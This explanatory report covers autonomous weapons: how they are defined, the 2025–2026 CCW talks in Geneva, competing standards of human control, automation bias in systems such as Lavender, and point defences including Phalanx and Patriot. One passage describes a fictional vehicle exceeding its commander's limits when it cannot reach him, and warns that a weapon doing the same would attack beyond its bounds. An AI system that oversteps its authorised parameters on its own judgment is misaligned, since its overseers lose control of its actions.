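# Autonomous weapons and defensive drone swarms: the arguments for and against removing humans from targeting decisions

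## What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Diplomats at United Nations talks call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them "killer robots". Some weapons that fit this definition, such as guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, have been in service for decades. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

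Much of the case for autonomous weapons rests on defence. Supporters argue that if an attacker sends more drones at once than people can shoot down one by one, some will get through, so the defender needs machines that pick their own targets, perhaps whole swarms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among the best-known opponents. He warned a House of Lords hearing that small autonomous weapons aimed at people would spread the way rifles do and could kill on the scale of a hydrogen bomb (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

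### Selecting and engaging

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the US Department of Defense's definition as the standard one: a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use much the same test. In military usage, "engage" means attack. "Select" means that a computation, rather than a person, determines which object within range of the weapon's sensors is attacked. The definition doesn't require the machine to have a mind, and Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only ever execute processes.

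A weapon therefore counts as autonomous because of how it functions. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Its shape does not matter, and neither does whether it uses artificial intelligence. Some autonomous weapons don't, as the news outlet Anews pointed out in November 2026, and even a landmine qualifies under the standard wording.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot watches the video, picks the target and fires. The drone may hold its altitude and fly home by itself, but neither function involves selecting a target.

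A homing missile is harder to classify because it steers itself all the way to its target after launch, but the pilot chose that target. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, this means it can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that flies at whatever enemy radar it finds transmitting is different because nobody picked that radar.

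According to Just Security, it is unclear how large a "group" can be under the Pentagon's reading before the operator is no longer selecting anything. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), addressed this question for the Geneva text in September 2026, in remarks recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that people have chosen the group if the attacking side's own personnel have identified a particular formation, but not if the system determines which objects to attack within a category such as "tanks".

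An ordinary automatic gun reloads itself, but a person aims it and holds the trigger. The same gun on a motorised mount, with a sensor that makes it open fire on anything moving inside a fenced strip, is a sentry gun, which is an autonomous weapon. Software that only recommends targets, by putting a ranked list on an officer's screen, is not an autonomous weapon. If the list goes straight to a launcher, the software and launcher together count as one, even if they are in separate machines, because the expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), defines the system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components.

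### One attack, step by step

A loitering drone is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, waits for a target and destroys itself when it hits one. Soldiers might send this drone to look for enemy tanks.

The drone's camera detects a warm patch against cooler ground. Software tracks the patch from frame to frame, so that it still counts as the same object after passing behind a tree. The software then classifies the object by comparing its outline, size and heat with a stored pattern for a tank and returning a score. If three objects score high enough, one must be selected as the target. The drone engages the target by diving at it and detonating its warhead. Somebody else must then assess the result, because the explosion destroys the drone.

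Military planners use a similar list, the "kill chain" of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood recommend assessing autonomy at each step rather than for the weapon as a whole. They find it much less troubling when a machine tracks a target that a soldier has already identified than when a machine finds the target and hands it over to the soldier. The order matters, presumably because a soldier who is handed a target starts from the software's identification of it.

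A human is "in the loop" if they approve each attack, "on the loop" if they watch the weapon and can stop an attack, and "out of the loop" if no one can approve or stop attacks after the weapon is activated. The same loitering drone can operate under any of these arrangements.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Drone | Drone | Drone |
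| Track | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Classify | Drone flags a match; operator checks it | Drone; operator can see the match | Drone |
| Select | Operator | Drone; operator can overrule | Drone |
| Engage | Drone, after the operator approves | Drone, unless the operator aborts | Drone |
| Assess | Operator, with other sensors | Operator, with other sensors | Other people or sensors, later |

With a human in the loop, the drone needs a working radio link and a person free to answer. If jamming cuts the link, the drone does not attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless the operator stops it. If it takes ten seconds to hit a target after matching it to a stored pattern, the operator has ten seconds to notice that the "tank" is a combine harvester, or less if she is watching six other drones. With a human out of the loop, the drone can attack even if the link has been dead since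 launch. People still choose the area, the hour, the stored pattern and whether to launch, but they make all of these choices beforehand.

The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is a matter of degree, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but the entry still treats it as an out-of-the-loop weapon, alongside the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because a person cannot monitor and react at anything like the machine's pace. *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, whereas the US definition counts a supervised weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous.

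### Target profiles, objects and people

The pattern stored in the drone's software is its target profile, meaning the shape, heat signature, speed or other sensor reading that the weapon treats as a target. A landmine's profile may be just a weight. For an interceptor drone, which is built to destroy other drones in flight, it might be a small object at a certain height, speed and heading. A profile describes only how an object appears to a sensor, not who owns it, what they are currently using it for or whether attacking it would be lawful.

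Anti-materiel weapons attack objects, and anti-personnel weapons attack people. The interceptor is anti-materiel. The tank-hunting drone is also anti-materiel because its target profile represents a vehicle, although it will probably kill the crew. A drone that searches for the outline and warmth of a human body is anti-personnel. Lundgren and Wood think the moral and legal questions are simpler when the targets are objects, because platforms often carry very distinct markers and some, such as an incoming missile, have nobody inside.

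In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes stricter limits. It asks states to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Among objects, it would permit attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. To show the risk of allowing other targets, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which can be a lawful target while it is carrying soldiers but may look the same to a sensor after it has dropped them off and returned to its ordinary route.

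### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon. Its duty of distinction requires attacking only military targets, so a loitering drone may lawfully hit a tank but not a tractor that looks like one from above.

Proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive civilian harm for the military advantage they bring. A weapon may correctly identify a tank parked against a full block of flats, but better image recognition does not settle whether destroying the tank justifies the harm to the residents. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as waiting until the road is empty or calling off the drone when an ambulance pulls up beside the target. With no human in the loop, nobody can make that decision during the attack, so the planners must limit its area and time in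 advance.

Attackers must also spare anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. Soldiers who climb out of a damaged vehicle with their hands up give off as much heat as they did before surrendering, so a weapon that identifies targets by heat alone could still attack them. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, and its concern covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

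### Swarms

A swarm is a number of drones that coordinate with one another without a person steering each one. A hundred drones with a hundred pilots are not a swarm, and neither are a hundred that fly preset routes and exchange no data. If twelve loitering drones search a valley as a swarm, they divide the ground between them; when one detects a radar vehicle, the nearest attacks it and the others spread out to cover the gap. Lundgren and Wood describe the military attraction as success through saturation, which means attacking with more weapons at once than the defence can engage in the time it has. They also judge that the technology is not yet fully mature.

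Swarming is separate from autonomous targeting. The twelve drones could divide the search among themselves and still wait for a person to approve each attack. But an operator may not be able to approve attacks quickly enough. If each approval takes twenty seconds and nine targets appear together, the last approval comes after three minutes. By then the target may be gone or, if it is an incoming drone, may have arrived.

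### Why the definitions differ

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a treaty would cover, so states have reasons to prefer one definition over another. The clearest example is a 2017 document from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which Lundgren and Wood quote. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Under that definition the tank-hunting drone is only automated, and Britain could build thousands without contradicting that statement.

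Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that Britain was "not denying itself anything except for weapons that may never exist". He also objected on practical grounds that a definition nothing satisfies leaves negotiators nothing to narrow down, whereas a broad one lets them go on to ban the weapons within it that meet certain conditions. Britain replaced the document in 2022 with softer wording, though Lundgren and Wood still find it narrower than the standard view. The 2017 threshold may seem easier to meet now that language models act on loosely worded instructions, but a treaty should not depend on whether a machine "understands intent".

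Philosophers have also proposed demanding definitions. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states, and may also have some ability to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could adequately test a weapon that reprograms itself in the field, so this definition makes every autonomous weapon illegal by definition. Their objection is a good one against definitions that require self-modification, but it is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's, which allows a weapon to change its rules but doesn't require it.

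*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes the GGE's September 2025 session in Geneva, where a few delegations wanted to add "identify" to the draft definition's "select and engage". "Identify" can mean recognising that an object matches a target profile, or drawing up the profile in the first place. Under the second meaning, the definition would exclude the loitering drone, because soldiers gave it its tank profile. The ICRC warned that it would also exclude many other autonomous weapons.

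Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded that the chair's next draft restored "identify". The CCW GGE on LAWS added a clarification that a system still counts when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed wording covers the tank-hunting drone. In den Bosch stated for the record that the wording depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

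Much air defence may well fall under the 2026 text's definition too. States had argued for a decade about the word "lethal". China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, among others, wanted to keep it, while Brazil, Mexico, Norway and others thought it unnecessary because lethality is an effect, not a property of a weapon. The text keeps the word and covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood complain that this includes many systems that shoot only at objects, because debris from a missile destroyed over a town can kill people below. They are right, but this matters less than it seems to because, as several delegations stressed in Varella's account, falling under the definition does not make a weapon prohibited. The prohibitions come in separate paragraphs.

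Lundgren and Wood conclude that no single definition will serve every purpose. They propose a base definition that is roughly the standard view with two corrections. The weapon must be "machine-based", which excludes war dogs and also human soldiers, who select and engage targets too. It must also have the relevant abilities "if properly functioning", so that a weapon is still regulated when it malfunctions. Lawyers, engineers or diplomats then add the details they need for their purpose: which steps of the attack the machine performs, whether it attacks people or objects, whether it moves, and whether it operates in a swarm. A rule against massacres by drone might specify mobile, swarming and anti-personnel weapons, while a safety standard for a ship's missile defence would specify a fixed, anti-materiel one. States would still have to agree on which of these versions a treaty governs.

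## What human control of a weapon consists of

Defining which weapons a rule would cover leaves open how much say people must keep over them once they are in use. Governments that accept the principle of human control disagree about nearly all of its details. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, but it said in September 2026 that human control is an important part of complying with IHL, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. It added that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control for itself.

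### Four standards

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a fear that weapons might range over a wide area for long periods without supervision. The paper finds no agreed definition, but takes four recurring elements from Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020). Operators need training and a clear display so that they can make informed decisions. They also need a way to intervene, whether by changing the weapon's settings, switching it off or stopping a particular attack, and enough time to understand the situation first. Engineers must test the weapon until it behaves predictably and reliably. Finally, a framework of accountability must cover the weapon from design to scrapping.

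The requirement for time is the hardest of these to meet because it applies during the attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) emphasizes a different element, the user's "functional understanding" of the weapon. This presumably means knowing what the weapon will react to and when, rather than how its software works.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Directive 3000.09, which its Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. In *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain that what counts as appropriate varies with the weapon, the mission and even the particular function of a weapon. A counter-drone system under heavy threat may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. Mako and Al-Thani take the standard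 to mean that commanders and operators can understand the weapon, intervene and override it when necessary. The directive also requires realistic testing and a legal review.

But the phrase sets no minimum, and judgement differs from control. A commander who thinks carefully before switching on a weapon that nobody can then stop has exercised judgement over the use of force without keeping control of it.

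American diplomats seem aware of the difference. In Geneva in March 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians or uphold the law. Their worry is understandable, since a person can act with good faith and care without being able to affect what the weapon does.

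The Geneva drafts used a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and attached measures to it. Under the December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself. They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy the measure if it blew itself up at the end of its flight.

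Neither of the first two standards expressly includes these limits on scale or the bar on self-modification. But the draft is weaker than meaningful human control in another respect, because it does not explicitly require that an operator have time to understand and stop an individual attack.

The wording shifted again in the last days of the talks. In its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and the Turkish delegate afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text has that order, only the judgment is expressly human, and a lawyer could argue that an automatic safeguard counts as control. Human Rights Watch doesn't read it that way, and the difference may turn out to be minor,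 though delegations spent years negotiating the wording.

Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and leaves the subordinate to work out how. The Prussian army developed this philosophy some 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it for a list of well-bounded actions that people authorise beforehand, like the directives patients sign about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues use the term more broadly, giving the machine authority to act within the commander's intent. It may even split its mission and delegate the pieces to other machines. Accountability then rests on the controls and norms of the whole unit instead of on one operator's ability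 to override.

Unlike the other standards, this one requires the machine to interpret an intention. Commanders would therefore need to practice communicating with the machine, in addition to the training in a weapon's limits that meaningful human control and the Geneva draft also call for.

The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails because it has entered a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour without hearing from him. The commander approves the detour when he learns of it.

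Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, and for an ambulance it probably is. It would be alarming if a weapon behaved the same way, because once it had determined that its orders no longer fitted the situation and had failed to reach anyone, it would attack outside its limits if the mission seemed to require it. The December 2025 draft's measure on mission parameters is meant to prevent this.

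### One interceptor battery

An imaginary air defence battery beside a power station illustrates what the standards mean in practice. It launches interceptor drones at incoming attack drones. Its target profile is a small object flying towards the station at a certain height and speed.

The officer in charge of a battery could control each shot. The battery detects and tracks an object, marks it as a match for the target profile, and waits for her to approve or refuse the launch. Or she could set limits beforehand and let the battery fire within them without her approving each shot. At dusk she restricts it to objects that fit the profile, inside a circle eight kilometres across that excludes the approach to a nearby airfield. She authorises up to twelve launches between midnight and four, after which the battery must stop until she renews the permission. She also keeps a switch that shuts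 everything down.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked delegations during the 2025 talks whether they accepted that people could, in some situations, exercise judgement and control before the system selects and engages a target. Turkey answered, in the United Nations transcript of September 2026, that the agreed text does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also left room for autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorised.

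An officer who approves each shot can make the same mistake as a battery firing on its own within limits set earlier. Suppose a hospital's courier drone carrying blood crosses the circle at two in the morning. It has the same size, height and speed as an attack drone, and for a minute it heads toward the power station. Under the limits set at dusk, the battery shoots it down. If the officer has to approve each shot, she sees a dot matching an attack drone and very likely approves the shot. She would refuse only if somebody had told her about the flight, and then she could also have excluded the courier's route at dusk.

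Approving each shot lets her use late information. If the hospital telephones at one minute to two, she can refuse the shot, whereas the limits set at dusk are already out of date. The shutdown switch would also save the courier, but it would leave the power station undefended. Control in advance therefore suits places where little changes overnight, such as an empty stretch of sea, better than a town where ambulances and repair crews move unannounced.

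The four standards come apart most clearly if jamming cuts the link between the officer and the battery at one o'clock.

| Standard | What the battery needs in normal use | Whether it may go on firing after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A trained officer who understands the display and has time to stop a particular launch | Doubtful, because she can no longer intervene |
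| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A reasoned decision that this much automation suits this threat | Yes, if the commander judged that acceptable beforehand |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Limits on targets, area, hours and number of launches, with no power to change its own mission | Yes, within those limits, if it can also shut itself down |
| Meaningful human command | A stated purpose and risk limits that the battery can interpret | Yes, and perhaps beyond the limits if the purpose seems to require it |

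The entries in the last column are inferences from the wording of each standard, and states would dispute them. The first entry is the least speculative. Hepworth and colleagues cite work by Baltzer and others for the point that meaningful human control may be impossible where a continuous link cannot be maintained, and treat this as a reason to abandon the standard.

### When the veto comes too late

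While the link works, the officer could let the battery fire by itself and watch for mistakes. This is called control "on the loop", and how much control it gives the officer depends on how much time there is to notice a mistake and stop it.

Suppose the battery launches at a new target every two seconds, and the officer needs six seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. After the first wrong launch, the battery launches again at two and four seconds. Her command takes effect at six seconds, just in time to prevent a fourth launch. The number of launches before she stops the battery, three in this case, is her reaction time divided by the interval between launches, rounded up. If she is busy with another screen and starts ten seconds late, her reaction time is sixteen seconds and the battery launches eight times.

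Those launches may not all be mistakes. If the battery has misidentified a single courier drone, the next two interceptors may be aimed at real attackers. But if it has misidentified a group of returning friendly drones, all three launches are mistakes, and the battery will keep making them until she notices.

The obvious remedy is for the battery to announce each target six seconds before launching, which would give her time to stop even the first wrong shot. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time. A battery that detects the drone several kilometres away has time to wait, but a gun defending the last few hundred metres does not. The delay need not reduce the rate of fire, because the battery can still announce a new target every two seconds.

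But three countdowns are then running at any moment. If the officer needs six seconds to check a target, she can check ten a minute, while the battery launches thirty interceptors a minute. Two-thirds of the launches therefore go ahead without anyone checking the target. Checking them all would take three officers, each handling a third of the targets without a pause.

Limits set in advance, such as the cap of twelve launches, hold even if the officer has fallen asleep or lost her link. The cap does allow up to twelve mistakes, whereas a working veto would stop a run of mistakes after three, so it makes sense to have both. For fast weapons, the number of engagements is the most important limit. The time limit adds little, because four hours at one launch every two seconds would permit 7,200 launches, far more than any such battery would have interceptors for.

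A battery that fires every two seconds under a six-second veto gives its operator too little time, judged by the elements that Hepworth and colleagues list, so it is not under meaningful human control in the usual sense. It could still satisfy the December 2025 draft. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) criticises the norms under discussion because they equate control with having a mechanism to intervene and a chain of people to hold accountable, which can create the conditions for human control but don't guarantee that anyone exercises it.

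### Whether a person in the loop controls anything

Making the weapon wait for a person to approve each attack would prevent vetoes from coming too late, but it would not ensure that the person's approval makes any difference.

The most discussed case is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza after October 2023 to list people as potential targets. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon because it doesn't fire anything, and a human approved the strikes. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, it produced tens of thousands of names, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, frequently giving little more than formal approval. The commentary also cites a reported error rate of 10% and rules that permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking Hamas target. These figures are second-hand allegations, not the findings of an inquiry.

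If these figures are roughly right, human review did very little. An officer who spends twenty seconds on each name reviews 180 names in an hour. With a 10% error rate, about 18 of those would be wrong, and his review would help only to the extent that he caught them. If he approved every name, all 18 would stay on the list with his authorisation.

Twenty seconds is more than three times as long as the air defence officer needed for her veto, and would be ample for her to decide whether a moving dot is a drone. Lavender's reviewers had to decide whether a man was a fighter and, if the strike was to hit his home, who else was in the building. No fixed number of seconds can therefore define meaningful review, because the time and evidence needed depend on the question. A reviewer who sees only the data the machine used has little basis for challenging its conclusion, however long he looks.

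People also tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is known as automation bias. Hepworth and colleagues describe the same danger as over-trust, in which overconfident operators fail to detect errors and malfunctions. They cite meta-analyses which found that people's trust in a robot depends more on its performance and attributes than on their own characteristics or surroundings. This suggests that operators may learn to stop checking a system that is right nine times out of ten. Under-trust is a problem too, because operators who don't use what the system can do often add to their own workload. The December 2025 draft told states to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", without saying how.

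In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) reviews the literature on drone swarms in disaster response and similarly concludes that a human in the loop is not enough. Software filters, combines, scores and ranks information before operators see it. Rules about oversight tend to reach operators as prompts on a dashboard, so they may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. For Longo, control requires that people can understand, contest and answer for what the system does. Lavender's reviewers had tens of thousands of names to get through, so they would have found it difficult to contest the system's output.

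Hepworth and colleagues report a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy with robots when humans gave the directions than when the machine did. The study measured willingness, so it can't show which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes. But an officer who confirms names from a machine's list is arguably closer to taking directions from the machine than the phrase "human in the loop" implies.

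An armed force could test whether human approval catches mistaken targets by slipping known false targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many the operators refuse. If they refuse almost none, the approval step delays attacks without making them more accurate.

### Whether control cancels the benefit of autonomy

Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to field an autonomous system and then restrict it until it meets human control requirements. Militaries want these machines because they decide faster than an enemy can and keep working after the enemy has jammed the radio. Direct human control is slower and needs a working radio link. The United States has also argued in Geneva, as summarised in the Lieber Institute commentary, that a fixed standard would weaken the forces that observe it against adversaries who don't. A rigid rule might keep operators in constant manual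 mode against fast-moving threats, according to the commentary.

The objection is sound against a duty to approve every shot, at least for a battery facing a saturation attack, because an officer who can check ten targets a minute cannot approve thirty.

The objection that human control is too slow and depends on a radio link is much weaker against limits set in advance, because an officer who sets them at dusk doesn't have to make a decision or be reachable when drones arrive at two in the morning. Hepworth and colleagues accept that meaningful human control need not include steering the machine remotely, and the commander in their story mostly sets limits beforehand. The battery could also still fire at attack drones under the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, since attack drones are such objectives. If the officer caps launches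 at twelve and cannot be reached when thirteen drones arrive, the thirteenth may hit the power station. But she can choose a higher cap, and she can authorize twelve more launches with one decision instead of twelve.

The objection is stronger for a weapon that people value because it searches a wide area for hours and finds targets that nobody foresaw. Tight limits on area, time and target type would remove most of the reason for having it. But its users cannot say in advance what it will attack, and standards of control exist to prevent that, so this loss is hardly a flaw in the limits.

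Prediction matters more when an officer sets limits and walks away, because she is relying on the battery to treat as an attack drone only what she expects it to. The ICRC told the expert group in August 2026 that human control is meaningful only if weapons are tested in realistic and variable conditions and their targeting functions are adequately predictable and reliable. The text that states adopted in early September omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had sought flexibility over human judgement.

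The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, says that the United States and Russia also removed a requirement for a human to check AI-selected targets before a strike. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions doesn't include this, and the December 2025 draft didn't plainly require a check of each target. The requirement may have entered a later draft, or the Post's sources may have meant the human legal assessment in the measure on the chain of command.

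None of this wording is binding yet. In November 2026 states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). For the battery, losing a per-target check would change little, because nobody could carry one out at that speed. Losing predictability would be worse, because if the officer doesn't know what the battery will misidentify as an attack drone, her limit of twelve launches only caps the number of mistakes before it stops.

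## Automatic defences already in use

For more than forty years, warships have carried guns that can fire without anyone approving each shot. The best known is the Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). It has attracted very little protest, even from organisations that want to ban killer robots.

### How the Phalanx selects a target

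The Phalanx is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. It is a 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels on a motorised mount. One radar searches for approaching objects, and a second tracks the target. An infrared camera helps with small boats and low, slow aircraft.

According to public descriptions of the Phalanx, the gun's software applies three tests to how an object moves. The object must be getting closer to the ship, it must be on course to hit the ship or still able to turn and hit it, and its speed must be within a set range. The crew can adjust this range within the system's limits. The software doesn't compare the object with a picture of a missile.

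An airliner flying away from the ship fails the first test, and a gull fails the third. A friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship could pass all three, because the gun has no equipment for telling friend from foe.

Once an object passes, the mount turns and the gun fires. The radar tracks both the shells and the target, so the software can correct the aim during the burst. It then assesses whether the target has been destroyed. General Dynamics (2024), which supplies the gun for the Phalanx, claims in a sales brochure that the whole system is the only deployed one of its kind that can perform every step from search to kill assessment "completely" autonomously. The US Navy has described the gun in nearly the same words.

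The engagement is very short. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, gives a maximum effective range of about 1,490 metres for one type of round. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in five seconds, and the shells take more than a second to travel it. The gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in 21 seconds at 4,500 rounds a minute, the higher of its two rates of fire.

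The Phalanx has two modes. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, it does everything itself while the crew watches from a control panel and can stop it. The radar starts tracking a missile before it comes into range, so the crew may have slightly longer than five seconds to intervene. Their most useful decision is whether to switch on automatic mode. They can leave it off in a friendly port or while their own helicopters are landing.

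### Four other systems

Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers. It combines a powerful radar with long-range missiles. Patriot is the US Army's mobile missile battery. Israel uses Iron Dome to protect its towns from rockets and Trophy to protect its tanks.

| System | Target | Place | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Aircraft and missiles | The sky around a warship, out to long range | The crew normally approves launches, but can set rules under which the ship fires automatically |
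| Patriot | Aircraft and missiles | The sky around a land battery | The crew approves launches in semi-automatic mode and supervises in automatic mode |
| Iron Dome | Short-range rockets and artillery shells | Towns and other defended areas | An operator receives a recommended response and must decide at once |
| Trophy | Anti-tank rockets and missiles | The immediate surroundings of one tank | The crew switches it on, and has no time to approve a shot |

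The Iron Dome entry follows Human Rights Watch, which says an operator gives the command to fire. *Warfare* instead counts Iron Dome as an out-of-the-loop weapon. Both descriptions may be fair, since an operator who has to decide immediately can do little except approve.

### Why these systems drew little opposition

*Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but put existing air defences in a separate category, "automatic weapons defense systems". It discussed the Phalanx, Iron Dome and two guns that protect military bases, the American C-RAM (a land-based Phalanx) and the German Mantis. Human Rights Watch thought these "seem to present less danger to civilians" because they are stationary and defensive and are designed to destroy munitions.

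The target is the most important part of this argument. An incoming missile has nobody inside it and cannot surrender, and very few harmless things move like one. The area also matters, because a crew can know roughly what is flying within two kilometres of its ship and can switch the gun off if that changes.

Human supervision is a much weaker reason for accepting these defences. Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, and Human Rights Watch's sources did not make clear whether the operator who "monitors" it can override it. The Human Rights Watch report quotes Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, as saying that C-RAM operators have half a second to overrule the machine and that few are willing to, an example of automation bias.

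Human Rights Watch's definition of a fully autonomous weapon includes weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision is so limited that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. A half-second veto seems to fit that description. Human Rights Watch avoided this conclusion by calling systems like the Phalanx automatic instead of autonomous, a distinction it took from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In his account, an automatic robot runs through a fixed sequence in a structured setting, like an arm painting cars, while an autonomous one adjusts to its sensors in an open environment. By that test the Phalanx looks autonomous, because it operates at sea and aims by what its radars detect from moment to moment. The better reason to treat it leniently is that it shoots at missiles close to the ship.

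The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012 drew a similar line. It regulated human-supervised weapons more lightly if forces used them for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" and did not let them select humans as targets. Human Rights Watch (2013), one of the American military's leading critics, said that this paralleled its own position.

Human Rights Watch wanted further study of these systems and warned that even a successful interception over a populated area can drop shrapnel on civilians. It also cited some evidence of their value, noting that twenty-two C-RAM systems had reportedly made more than 100 successful interceptions and given troops more than 2,000 warnings.

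### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot fits this argument less well than the Phalanx does, because it also shoots at crewed aircraft and covers a far larger area. Fox News reported that Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy fighter.

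About 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a third aircraft, a US Air Force F-16, which escaped after its pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile. No soldiers were injured. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi and "did the right thing".

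Patriot has two ways of telling friends from enemies. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify each object on the radar and show the result to the crew as an icon. The battery also transmits a coded challenge, and equipment on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. If no reply comes, the crew has to rely on the icon and whatever else it knows about the aircraft in the area.

The Tornado sent no valid reply. As it descended towards its base in Kuwait, Patriot's computers classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed the missile was heading for them, and fired. A British board of inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had understood the wider situation in the air. It also named the battery's "autonomous operation" as a contributory factor,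 meaning that the battery was operating without its normal links to headquarters and other units, not that it had fired by itself. Those links might have told the crew whose aircraft it was.

The same ambiguity appears in a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Its advice that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units" probably referred to isolated batteries. But the briefing also recommended that crews operate Patriot manually rather than automatically, and that commanders designate safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance. It acknowledged that Patriot had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises and tests in the region.

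Patriot also misclassified the Navy pilot's aircraft. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the incident as a death "upon approval to fire", so a person seems to have had some part in that decision too.

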